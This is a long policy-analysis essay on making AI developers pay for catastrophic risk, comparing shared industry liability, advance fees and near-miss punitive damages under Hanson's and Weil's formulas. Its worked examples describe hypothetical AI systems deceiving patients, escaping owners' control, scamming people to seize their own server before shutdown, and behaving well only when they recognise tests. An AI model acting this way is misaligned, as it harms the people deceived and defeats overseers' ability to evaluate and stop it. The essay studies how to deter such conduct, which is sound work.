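A government could instead let only companies with enough assets engage in the activity. That works for harm up to the required amount, but it also excludes firms that ought to be allowed in. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected harm is only $100,000. Some firms would pay $100,000 to operate the plant but do not have millions. For AI, a requirement of $1 trillion in net assets would have excluded every company in Trout's 2025 survey and amounted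 to a ban.

Courts can also extend liability to others connected with the injurer, such as an employer, a parent company or, in some cases, a shareholder. This makes more assets available to pay damages, and it makes the injurer safer if those others have some control over its conduct. In 2025 investors valued xAI at about $80 billion, while Musk, who backed it, was worth around $374 billion. A court that could reach a founder's fortune as well as the company's assets could collect more after a disaster, but still far less than $16 trillion.

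Safety regulation has no such ceiling. A rule that a developer must obey before it trains or releases a system works the same way whether the danger is a small accident or extinction, because nobody has to collect damages afterwards. Regulation is instead limited by what the regulator knows. Friedman argues that AI companies have more expertise than the officials who supervise them and that the technology changes faster than the rules. A law that required audits only for models above a certain size, for instance, would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. Regulation also does not charge a company for the risk that remains after it has complied, so the company may still do too much of the activity.

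Criminal penalties can deter someone who has no money left to lose, since a bankrupt executive can still go to prison, though Shavell notes that imprisonment is expensive for society. But a law against causing a catastrophe needs a surviving court to enforce it, so it fails for the same reason a lawsuit does. Prosecutors can enforce a law against reckless behaviour before any harm occurs, but they then need to know what counts as reckless, which is the same problem regulators face.

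Shavell also considers banning liability insurance, so that injurers risk their own assets, but he suspects this would usually discourage too much activity. He thinks the flaws in each remedy are a reason to use several together.

His list does not include multiplying damages, which would not make an injurer pay more money than it has. The near-miss awards would instead collect earlier, while the defendant can still pay.

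### Sharing the liability across the industry

Friedman would apply extended liability to a company's competitors. If a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, every other frontier developer would have to help cover the rest. He takes the idea from the guaranty associations that American states run for insurers, in which surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. A formula would set each developer's share by how risky it was, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

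Suppose five developers have $200 billion each, and one of them causes $600 billion of harm. Under ordinary liability, the victims receive $200 billion. Under Friedman's scheme, the other four developers pay the remaining $400 billion, or $100 billion each if the formula treats them as equally risky. This gives the industry as a whole a reason to prevent any disaster causing up to $1 trillion of harm, the sum of its assets.

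The company that caused the disaster still loses only its own $200 billion. Extra care has to come from its rivals, who would now lose money if it caused a disaster and would want to monitor it. Friedman suggests that they might agree on common safety standards and outside audits, or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. At present a developer that builds such a tool gains little from it, because others can copy it. Friedman would also exempt this cooperation from antitrust law, in case a court saw it as collusion.

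Sharing the cost of disasters could also make each company more careless. Friedman's simplest answer is that the other companies should pay nothing until the one responsible has used up all its assets. But he worries about bankrupting a developer that may be close to an important safety advance, so he considers softer rules, such as treating the others' payments as loans that it must repay. He acknowledges that the scheme needs effective liability law, since companies that rarely lose lawsuits have little reason to fear paying for one another.

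The choice of formula may be a bigger problem. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a company is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety without shrinking would owe the same share as before. An AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of every AI company at once, just when the surviving companies had to pay. A disaster that cost as much as the pandemic would bankrupt all five companies in the example and leave $15 trillion unpaid.

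### Charging a fee before the disaster

Trout proposed that the government insure developers against risks that no company or group of companies could pay for, and charge them in advance. Any developer that trained an AI system with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters that commercial insurers would not cover.

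The fee is meant to reflect the expected harm. A government agency would decide how bad various disasters would be, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely they were. Suppose the agency values a disaster at $10 trillion, and the experts put the chance that a particular training run will lead to it at one in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the risk would save $500 million on its next run.

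Nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has never happened, so the survey needs another way to reward honest answers. Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the survey question is whether the chance of some disaster is above 1%. On average the experts predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Because "yes" is more common than predicted, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method relies on the fact that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than other people do. An expert who believes the answer is yes will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many agree, and can expect to earn most by answering yes.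 This works only if the expert thinks most of the others are answering honestly too.

Developers would take part because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not, but they would have a reason to play down the risk. Trout suggests excluding a developer's answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. Most of the group would be independent experts, and the government would fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers.

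The government could spend the fees on safety research. Such research helps every developer, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. To offset that temptation, Trout favours a matching system that gives most to projects with many separate backers. Under the usual formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with $16 million, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets nothing extra.

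The fee still works as an incentive when the disaster is too large for the government to cover, because the developer pays it beforehand. For extinction, the promise to compensate victims means nothing, so the fee is only a tax on dangerous training runs. Trout describes his scheme this way, and he prefers it to Weil's near-miss awards partly because he thinks it would show developers more clearly which risks to reduce.

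The scheme's success would depend on how closely the fee followed each developer's behaviour. American nuclear operators used to pay the government an indemnity fee that depended only on a plant's maximum power output. Trout criticises that fee because, once the plant was designed, the operator could not lower it by being careful. Yet his own sample survey question is about the risk from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power, and he recommends basing the fee on that amount. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for training runs of the same size. He does mention individual fees, and without them the scheme would encourage only smaller training runs.

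The survey also rewards experts for being honest, even when they are wrong. If most of them share a mistaken belief about how dangerous a system is, the fee will reflect that mistake. Trout says the method needs more testing, but no test could compare the experts' estimates with the actual frequency of human extinction.

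## How awards based on an unrealised catastrophe would be calculated

Trout would charge for a disaster before anyone has suffered harm, while Hanson and Weil would wait until the victims of a near miss sued. Weil describes the latter approach as pulling the expected liability forward from a catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages to a smaller case.

Weil prefers to wait because he thinks people can judge a system's dangers better once it has failed in some particular way. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says he has long supported taxes on carbon dioxide, since every tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Two AI systems of the same size, however, may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

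### Hanson's multiplier

Hanson did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He is less worried than some people about an AI disaster in the near future, and in *Foom Liability* he looked for a rule that would help a great deal if the danger is high and cost little if it is low. A court using his rule would not estimate how likely a catastrophe was. It would count the features that the accident shared with the scenario he had in mind, and then apply a formula:

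*D = (M + H) × F^N*

Here *D* is the total award and *H* is the harm to the victims. Whoever adopted the policy would choose *M*, a positive sum of money, and *F*, a number greater than one. *N* is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, had owners who monitored it negligently, underwent a great change in values, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole property that did not belong to its owners. Weil's formula also contains an *N*, but there it is an amount of money.

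The full scenario requires a long chain of specific events, so Hanson thinks it plausible that for every case in which all of them happen, there would be many more in which only some do. For example, an AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control but lack the abilities to do much damage. Hanson argues that if owners had to pay more the closer an incident came to the full scenario, their efforts to avoid such incidents would also make the worst case less likely.

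In Weil's drug trial example, an AI system manipulates patients into taking part. Suppose the patients' injuries come to $100 million, *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. The system acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks and deceived people intentionally, so *N* is 3. The award is $110 million multiplied by 27, or $2.97 billion. If the court also found that the owners had monitored the system negligently, *N* would be 4 and the award would be $8.91 billion.

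*M* matters most when an alarming incident does little damage. Suppose an accident meets seven of the conditions but the only victim loses $10,000. Without *M*, the award would be about $22 million. With *M* at $10 million, it would be about $22 billion.

Somebody still has to judge the risk in order to choose *F*. For an accident that meets all eight conditions, the rule multiplies damages by 256 if *F* is 2 and by 100 million if *F* is 10. Hanson accepts that people would argue over these values, but they would do so once, when they adopted the policy, instead of in every trial.

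### Weil's formula

Weil starts from the size of the risk itself. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he gives the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff, *S*, as

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*N* is the uncollectable expected harm. To find it, a court would take each catastrophe too large to lead to a paid judgment, multiply the loss by its probability, and add up the results. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Weil describes *N* as the area under a risk curve beyond the point where insurance runs out. The developer should pay *N* in punitive damages across all the lawsuits over the near miss, and the two fractions determine each plaintiff's share.

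The first fraction is the plaintiff's share of the ordinary harm. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total harm from the defendant's conduct that a court could compensate.

The second fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. *EP* is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to that injury. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *EA* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms, so a plaintiff whose injury is more closely connected to the catastrophe than average receives more than a proportional share. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the formula should weight elasticity heavily, because developers might otherwise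 prevent the near misses while doing little to reduce the catastrophic risk.

Only relative elasticity counts, however. If every injury in a case had an elasticity of 0.01, *EP/EA* would equal 1 for each plaintiff and the developer would still owe all of *N*. A court would therefore need a separate test for whether the injuries are related closely enough to a catastrophe to justify any charge.

Weil is also ambiguous about *CT*. He defines it as an expected harm, but then says that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system has done, since its owner will presumably withdraw it once the flaw comes to light. If a system had a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm and then did it, the expected harm was $10 million. Dividing by $10 million instead of $100 million makes every punitive award ten times as large. The right divisor for incentives depends on how likely the near miss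 was beforehand. The calculations below use the harm done, which fits Weil's statement that the awards should total *N*.

### The drug trial as a near miss

Weil suggests several reasons why the system in the drug trial harmed perhaps a few hundred patients and did nothing worse. Its only goal may have been to complete the trial, or it may have planned only a few months ahead or understood too little about its own situation. The people who deployed it presumably believed it was safe, and if they were wrong about that, they couldn't have been sure it would fail in such a limited way. A developer that could show good reason to be confident in those limits would have taken a smaller risk, so *N* would be lower.

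Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Weil for The Cognitive Revolution, asked what the drug trial was a near miss for. Weil answered that it depends on what the system could do. A system that could not build a biological weapon, for example, may have posed little catastrophic risk, while a highly capable one that happened to have narrow goals could have posed a great deal. On this view, most of the evidence about *N* would come from the system's abilities, and the deception matters because it suggests that the system might use them badly.

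The connection is easier to see in two other examples, where a court could at least name the catastrophe that nearly happened. Labenz imagined someone using AI to make a pathogen that sickens a few people but doesn't spread from person to person. In the AXRP interview, Weil described an AI system that scams people on the internet to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down.

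### From one in a million to $80 billion

Suppose that training and deploying the drug-trial system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the figure Weil uses. US regulatory agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the loss of eight billion people comes to $80 quadrillion. A millionth of that is $80 billion, which is *N* if extinction is the only catastrophe to consider.

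A smaller catastrophe may add little. Weil also mentions a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Those deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, so this risk adds $1 billion to *N*, although it is a hundred times as likely as extinction.

The price of a life is open to dispute. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each leaves out future generations and applies an American figure to the whole world. American tort law would produce a lower number. Weil explains that in almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no bereaved relatives would be left. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would award nothing, but he would like legislatures to change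 the rule.

Uncertainty about the probability has a larger effect. *N* would be $8 billion if the probability were one in 10 million, and $8 trillion if it were one in 10,000. The larger figure is about 40 times the cash that Anthropic may have after its share sale.

If 200 patients each suffered $500,000 of harm, and the elasticity were the same, the $80 billion would be split equally among them. Each would be owed $400 million in punitive damages, or 800 times the harm. Because the formula divides a fixed sum, the developer would owe the same $80 billion if only two patients had been hurt, and each would receive $40 billion.

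Neither Hanson nor Weil thinks the victims should keep all the money. Weil considers diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would require legislation. In a note added in 2024, Hanson says the victims should get "not much more than D", with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient. *D* is the entire award, so he presumably meant *H*, the harm they suffered. Who receives the money doesn't affect deterrence as long as the developer pays it and the victims still have enough reason to sue.

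### Making the awards add up

Weil wants the punitive awards to total *N*, but he calls *EA* an average without saying how to weight it. Adding up the awards to all the plaintiffs gives

*total = (N/EA) × sum of (CP/CT) × EP*

This equals *N* only if *EA* equals the sum on the right, the average elasticity weighted by each plaintiff's share of the damages.

Suppose the drug trial injured two groups. The system deceived the first group into taking part, and they suffered $60 million of harm. The second group volunteered knowingly but suffered $40 million of harm because the system misread their medical records. Precautions against deception would reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so the first group's elasticity is 1. Precautions against misread records would reduce that risk much less, so the second group's is 0.2. The average weighted by harm is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared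 with a simple average of 0.6.

| Group | Harm | Elasticity | Punitive award if *EA* = 0.68 | Punitive award if *EA* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | $60 million | 1 | $70.6 billion | $80 billion |
| Patients with misread records | $40 million | 0.2 | $9.4 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Total | $100 million | | $80 billion | $90.7 billion |

With the simple average, the developer pays 13% more than *N*. If the deceived patients had instead suffered $40 million of harm and the others $60 million, the weighted average would be 0.52, and with the simple average of 0.6 the developer would pay 13% too little.

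This is easy to fix in theory, but plaintiffs sue at different times and in different states, so the first jury would need to know the damages and elasticities of people who had not yet sued. If later plaintiffs turned out to have closer connections to the catastrophe than expected, a court would have to revise *EA* after some awards had already been paid.

### What the developer should have known

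Weil would estimate *N* as of the decision that created the risk, such as the decision to train or deploy the system. The court would ask what expected harm a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had, or should have had, at the time, so a developer could not lower the figure by failing to run an obvious test.

The date at which a court estimates the risk matters because a near miss changes the estimate in two directions. It raises the probability that the system was badly flawed, but lowers the probability that this system will ever cause a catastrophe, since its owner will probably recall and retrain it. Suppose the evidence at deployment pointed to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the investigation after the drug trial found a hidden defect that made the true chance one in a thousand. A court using hindsight would charge $80 trillion for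 a danger the developer could not have seen. A court that considered only the remaining danger would charge almost nothing, because the system is no longer in use. Neither sum would match the risk that the developer could have weighed when it decided to deploy the system.

Weil proposes to estimate that risk with model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list specific ways the system could cause an uncollectable catastrophe. For each one, some tests would estimate the probability that the system is capable of it, and others the probability that the system would do it if able. Suppose the tests suggested a 1% chance that the system could make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if able. Multiplying the two gives a one-in-a-million risk, and so $80 billion.

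Weil says that adding up the results for the tested pathways would give a lower bound for *N*, because evaluators will not think of every pathway. This holds only if their estimates for those pathways are not too high. The tests would also miss some dangers, since a system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would receive a low estimate even if it was dangerous. Weil suggests also looking at broader warning signs, such as whether the system seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems.

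He is less consistent about what evaluators may learn from the near miss. In his written proposal, they can use it to choose which pathways to examine but should not change their probability estimates because of it. In the AXRP interview, he says that a court can update on the way the system failed, but not too much. The two positions are consistent if the failure counts only as evidence of what the developer knew or should have known. Jurors who have just heard from injured patients may find it hard to use the failure only in that way.

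### Formulas and juries

American juries would usually set the amount of these awards, while judges would decide whether the law allowed them. Weil expects each side to call its own experts on how dangerous the system was. He points out that juries already put a value on pain and suffering, which is also hard to quantify. He accepts that *N* may have no single correct value and would let the jury choose any value that reasonable people could have reached.

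He is not very worried about mistakes, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. This is sound if the errors cancel out in dollars, but estimates of a tiny probability are more likely to be off by a multiple. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it ten times too high or ten times too low. Half award $800 billion and half award $8 billion, so the average is $404 billion, about five times too much, even though juries are no more likely to overestimate the odds than to underestimate them.

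Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely, and to leave out much of the available information. He suspects developers would find strong legal teams a less risky investment than safety measures.

Hanson's formula would give juries less to estimate. Weil says this was Hanson's purpose, but thinks the formula would achieve it less well than it seems. Many of the eight conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide, for example, whether a system that partly improves itself counts as self-improving. In the drug trial, with *F* at 3, each such decision would triple the award or cut it by two-thirds. Weil also sees no good reason to weight all eight conditions equally, and finds the formula as a whole fairly arbitrary.

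The drug trial illustrates his complaint. Hanson's formula gave $2.97 billion when *F* was 3, while the expected harm in Weil's version was $80 billion. Raising *F* to 9 would bring Hanson's award to about $80 billion. But a fourth condition would then raise it to about $722 billion, even if that condition had not made extinction nine times as likely. Choosing *F* to match the expected harm in one case therefore doesn't ensure that the formula will come close to it in others.

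Weil's formula would measure the right quantity, but he acknowledges that it depends on numbers nobody yet knows how to estimate well. He would welcome a simpler rule that approximated it and left juries with only a few manageable questions. A legislature could require juries to follow such a rule. Without a statute, he thinks judges would be unlikely to impose one, although an expert witness could recommend it. So he and Hanson disagree more about whether a formula good enough to bind juries exists than about whether one is desirable. Weil thinks none exists yet, and the arithmetic above supports his view. But his alternative gives up most of the predictability that Hanson wanted, and a developer that can't predict an award will find it hard to decide which precautions are worth paying for.

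### Later proposals

The idea has gained some support since Weil's first paper. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic, uninsurable AI risks, together with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. A later version of Weil's paper, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, still refers to punitive damages in its subtitle and is due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 (cited in Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a February 2026 talk, Weil paired punitive damages with insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

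Other writers, such as Friedman and Trout, have mostly taken different approaches. Ramakrishnan favours negligence as the main form of tort liability for AI, but thinks regulation that applies before any harm occurs is urgently needed.

Weil has also helped write state bills in Rhode Island and New York. The bills' central rule would make a developer strictly liable when its AI system did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or could have foreseen it. That would help the drug-trial patients win compensation, but it would not set the amount a court should add for the catastrophe. In a later essay for LawAI, Weil acknowledges that such a charge may not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce a near miss first.

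## Whether dividing by the chance of payment still works

A near miss may never happen. The drug-trial system might have recruited patients honestly for years, or it might have behaved well until the day it caused a disaster. In either case there would have been no near miss to sue over, and the developer would have paid nothing for the risk it took. So a developer deciding whether to deploy a system will discount any award by the chance of ever having to pay it. The firm with the toxic leaks discounted its damages in the same way, and dividing the harm by *p*, the chance of being held liable, corrected for that.

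A near-miss award needs a similar correction. The derivations below are original: they start from Weil's definitions but do not come from his work.

### The division inside Weil's formula

Let *q* be the trigger probability, the chance that a near miss occurs and leads to a lawsuit in which a court can make a catastrophe-based award. Suppose a system can produce only one kind of near miss, which does harm *c*. The expected collectable harm is then *qc*.

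Weil's formula gives each plaintiff a share of *N*, the uncollectable expected harm, in proportion to *CP/CT*. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines *CT* as the total expected compensable harm, so here *CT* is *qc*. If the near miss happens, the plaintiffs' compensatory damages add up to *c*. With only one kind of injury, the elasticities cancel out, and the punitive damages for all the plaintiffs together are

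*S = N × c/(qc) = N/q*

The developer pays this with probability *q*, so before deployment it expects to pay

*q × (N/q) = N*

This is the same rule as for undetected harm, with *N* in place of the harm and *q* in place of the chance of being held liable. Weil's formula has no explicit division by a probability because *CT* already includes one.

The result also holds when a system can fail in several ways. Suppose the drug-trial system has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of harm by deceiving patients and a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm by falsifying safety data. Each failure adds $10 million to *CT*, for a total of $20 million. If *N* is $80 billion and the elasticities are equal, the award is $400 billion for the deception and $4 trillion for the falsified data. The developer expects to pay $40 billion for each, or $80 billion in all.

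### Expected harm or harm done

Weil also describes *CT* as the harm the system "has actually done". On that reading *CT* is *c*, the award is *N*, and the developer expects to pay only *qN*. The difference is large when near misses are unlikely. The figures below assume that *N* is $80 billion and *q* is 10%.

| Meaning of *CT* | Award after a near miss | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (*qc*) | $800 billion | $80 billion |
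| Harm done (*c*) | $80 billion | $8 billion |

Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, and only the larger award achieves this. He also says that a precaution that reduces *CT* but leaves *N* unchanged would not reduce the punitive damages a developer expects to pay, unless it eliminated compensable harm altogether. That is true if *CT* is the expected harm. A developer that halved *q* to 5% would face an award half as often, but the award would double to $1.6 trillion, so the developer would still expect to pay $80 billion. If *CT* is the harm done, the same precaution halves the expected payment to $4 billion, even though a catastrophe is as likely as before.

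Craswell warns that, for the ordinary multiplier, a court should not calculate *p* only for defendants who happened to leave enough evidence for their victims to win. All of them were held liable, so *p* would be 1 and damages would not be multiplied. A court that divides by the harm done makes a similar mistake, because it treats the near miss as if it had been certain to happen.

The two readings give nearly the same result when a system causes many small harms. If it handles a million transactions, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of costing someone $1,000, the expected harm is $1 million and the actual harm will almost certainly be close to it. A lawsuit is also nearly certain, so dividing by *q* changes little. The choice between them matters for a rare event such as the drug trial. When the 200 patients shared $80 billion, each received 800 times the harm. Under the reading that gives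 the right incentive, each would receive $4 billion, or 8,000 times the harm.

### Near misses that never reach court

Some near misses will go undetected. Patients may never learn that an AI system deceived them, or may blame the drug for their injuries. The trigger probability, *q*, is therefore the chance that a near miss happens multiplied by the chance that it leads to a judgment. If a near miss has a 20% chance of happening, and half of near misses lead to a judgment, *q* is 10%.

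Weil's definition of *CT* covers any harm that a court could compensate, whether or not anyone sues. Applied literally, it would make *CT* equal to 20% of *c* in this example and the award $400 billion. The developer would pay that only 10% of the time, so its expected payment would be $40 billion, half of what it should be. To get the right award, the court has to count only the near misses that would reach court. The chance of escaping liability, which Polinsky and Shavell set out to correct for, therefore also affects the calculation for catastrophes.

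Awards this large would at least make some escapes from payment less common. The bitten motel guests mostly stayed out of court because their claims were too small, but few people would let legal costs stop them from suing for $4 billion. The developer would mainly escape paying for near misses that nobody noticed or could trace to it.

### What the court has to know

For a hidden leak, the court starts with harm that has already happened. The victims submit medical bills and clean-up invoices, the firm disputes them, and the court decides on a figure for *H*. Craswell notes that the court then needs only one more number, the defendant's chance of being held liable. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, treats being able to work from actual harm as liability's main advantage over a tax. When a tanker spills oil, a court only has to measure the damage and does not need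 to know how likely the spill was.

A near-miss award lacks this advantage because *N* is a forecast of a loss that did not occur. The court has to estimate the risk itself, just as a tax authority would. It also has to estimate *q*, and errors in the two numbers can compound. If a court puts *N* ten times too high and *q* at 5% instead of 10%, the award is $16 trillion, 20 times what it should be.

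Both sides would spend heavily arguing about these numbers. Craswell gives the example of a firm that did $5 million of harm and had roughly a 20% chance of being held liable. If it persuades the court that the chance was really 25%, its damages fall from $25 million to $20 million. The firm saves $5 million, as much as it would save by winning the whole case if the court awarded only compensatory damages. In the drug trial, persuading the court that *q* was 20% instead of 10% would save the developer $400 billion. So the developer would have a reason to argue that its system had always been likely to injure patients, while the patients' lawyers would have a reason to call the accident a fluke. Each argument could backfire, because a system that was likely to deceive patients may also seem more likely to cause a catastrophe.

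#### How careful the developer was

When some harm goes undetected, the court can set the award without knowing what precautions the firm took, because a more careful firm has fewer accidents and so pays less often.

Near-miss awards work differently. Leaving compensatory damages aside, a developer that spends *x* on care has expected costs of

*x + q(x) × N(x)/q(x) = x + N(x)*

This is the right total, but the developer faces it only if the court estimates *N* and *q* for the care that this particular developer took. No catastrophe has happened, so lowering the risk of one does not reduce the number of catastrophes the developer pays for.

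Suppose a developer could spend $10 billion to halve its system's chance of causing extinction without changing the chance of a near miss. *N* would fall from $80 billion to $40 billion. If the court could see this, it would cut the award from $800 billion to $400 billion, and the developer would save $40 billion in expected damages. But if the court used an industry average of $80 billion for *N*, the award would be $800 billion either way, and the developer would gain nothing from the spending. A fixed award would give the right incentive only if near misses became rarer in the same proportion as catastrophes.

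A single multiplier of *1/p* works only if the defendant's behaviour does not affect *p*. This can almost never be true of *q*, which includes the chance that the near miss happens. A developer may even reduce *q* without reducing the catastrophic risk much, as Weil accepts in his comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The court would therefore have to calculate *q* separately for each developer. A developer that reduced *q* to 1% without changing *N* would then face an award of $8 trillion. This is a more extreme version of the case in which the careful leaking firm pays $50 million while the careless one pays $24 million.

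#### Whether the cases resemble each other

With a multiplier of four, a firm pays for three leaks that no court has seen, in addition to the one in court. This is reasonable if the hidden leaks are like the one in court, which investigators can sometimes check by digging up old sites or testing the groundwater.

Nobody can check in this way whether a near miss resembles the catastrophe it stands for. Trout objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. The drug-trial system may have deceived patients because it understood too little about its own situation to realise someone would catch it. A system that understood more might never make that mistake, and could be far more dangerous.

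Such a system might produce no near miss at all, the weakness Weil concedes in his LawAI essay. If *q* were one in 10,000, charging for an *N* of $80 billion would require an award of $800 trillion. If *q* were zero, a court would never have a case in which to make an award, however large *N* was.

### When the award exceeds the developer's assets

A developer cannot pay $800 trillion, and few could pay $800 billion. If *W* is everything a court could collect from it and the victims receive *c* in compensation, at most *W − c* is left for punitive damages. The developer pays them with probability *q*, so the most it can expect to pay is

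*q(W − c)*

The award can make the developer expect to pay all of *N* only if *N* is no larger than this.

Suppose *W* is $500 billion, more than twice the cash that Anthropic seems to have, and *c* is $100 million. If *q* is 10%, the limit is just under $50 billion, so the developer avoids more than a third of the $80 billion it should expect to pay. The limit falls as *q* falls.

| Trigger probability (*q*) | Award needed to charge for $80 billion | Most the developer could pay | Expected payment |
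|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $400 billion | $499.9 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $499.9 billion | $50 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $499.9 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $499.9 billion | $0.5 billion |

The developer can pay the full charge only if *q* is at least 16%. Below that, the near-miss lawsuit has the same judgment-proof problem that the awards were meant to solve. With *q* at 10%, a developer that cut *N* from $80 billion to $60 billion would still face an award of $600 billion, more than it could pay, so the cut would not lower its expected payment. That payment would start to fall only once *N* was below about $50 billion.

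A court could avoid bankrupting the developer by dividing by the harm done instead of the expected harm. The award would then be $80 billion, which the developer could pay, but the developer would expect to pay only $8 billion. That is still more than under ordinary liability, where it would expect to pay nothing for extinction. A capped award can therefore discourage a developer from deploying a dangerous system at all, even if it gives little reason to make the system slightly safer.

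The ordinary multiplier has the same limit, and Craswell adds that a larger penalty may encourage firms to operate with less capital. Jurors' reluctance to award sums that seem too large can also limit the penalty. If juries in near-miss cases refused to go above $50 billion, a developer with a *q* of 10% would expect to pay at most $5 billion, however rich it was.

One solution Craswell considers is to catch more violations. If a violation does $5 million of harm, raising the chance of liability from 25% to 50% cuts the necessary award from $20 million to $10 million, which more firms can pay. A government could likewise try to bring more near misses to light, for instance by requiring developers to report incidents. In the earlier example, near misses had a 20% chance of happening and half of them led to a judgment. If all of them led to a judgment, *q* would rise to 20% and the necessary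 award would fall to $400 billion, which a developer with $500 billion could pay.

This helps only if near misses are fairly common. If a system has a 1% chance of producing one, *q* cannot exceed 1% even if every near miss leads to a judgment. The developer would then expect to pay at most $5 billion.

### Charging the developer before deployment

A court that could measure *N* would not need a near miss to charge for it. It could add the charge to any lawsuit against the developer, even one over a collision with a delivery van, as long as it divided *N* by the chance of such a lawsuit. More simply, the government could collect *N* when the developer deployed the system. Payment would then be certain (*q* = 1), so the developer would owe $80 billion instead of facing a one-in-ten chance of owing $800 billion.

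Shavell notes in his 2005 survey that an injurer can often afford to pay for a risk when it could not pay for the harm. If a firm with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage, it can pay only a tenth of the damage, but it can easily pay a tax equal to the expected harm of $10,000. A developer with $500 billion could pay an advance fee for any *N* up to $500 billion, but under a near-miss award with *q* at 10%, it could pay for an *N* of only about $50 billion. Trout, who proposes a fee on each training run, adds that a fee turns a large, uncertain later cost into a smaller, certain one.

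A fee would also affect developers who think the danger is imaginary. A developer that is sure its system is safe will expect never to pay a near-miss award, but it cannot ignore an $80 billion fee. When the host of AXRP raised this problem, Weil agreed that it was a fair criticism of liability on its own. He proposed also requiring insurance, since an insurer would be more cautious. That would help with smaller accidents, but Weil says that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Even if such a policy covered punitive damages, an insurer that put *q* at 10% would expect to pay at most $1 billion towards an $800 billion award, and would not charge much more than that for the risk.

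#### Why Weil would still wait

Weil replies that nobody can yet assess how risky a system is when its developer deploys it, and that the risk will be easier to see once the system has done harm in a particular way. He adds that if anyone could assess the risk perfectly in advance, the government could simply decide whether to allow the system, although a tax might still be useful because the benefits would be uncertain.

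Shavell's 2010 model gives this reply some support. In one version, some injurers are more dangerous than others, such as tankers with weak hulls, but the tax depends only on how much oil they carry. The government can do no better than charge everyone for the average risk, so owners of safe ships carry too little oil and owners of dangerous ships carry too much. In another version, owners can train their crews or hire a pilot boat, but the tax doesn't reflect this, so they take no precautions. Liability deals with both problems because safer owners cause fewer spills and pay less often. But some victims never sue, and Shavell finds that liability is better only if the chance of a lawsuit is high enough, and that a tax is better if injurers are sufficiently alike. His companion article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, suggests that such considerations help explain why governments use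 taxes mainly for pollution and rely on liability for most other accidents.

AI developers probably differ at least as much as tanker owners. Suppose two developers deploy systems of the same size, but a careless one creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a careful one a one-in-10-million chance. Their *N*s are $80 billion and $8 billion. An agency that could see only the size of the systems would charge each the average, $44 billion. The careful developer would pay $36 billion too much, the careless one would pay $36 billion too little, and neither could reduce its fee by taking more care.

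Near-miss awards would do better only if a trial could tell the two developers apart. In Shavell's model, this happens automatically because more dangerous injurers cause more harm and pay for it. A near-miss court would have to estimate *N* to tell them apart. Here Weil's reply is in tension with his own proposal, under which evaluators should not revise their probability estimates because of the near miss.

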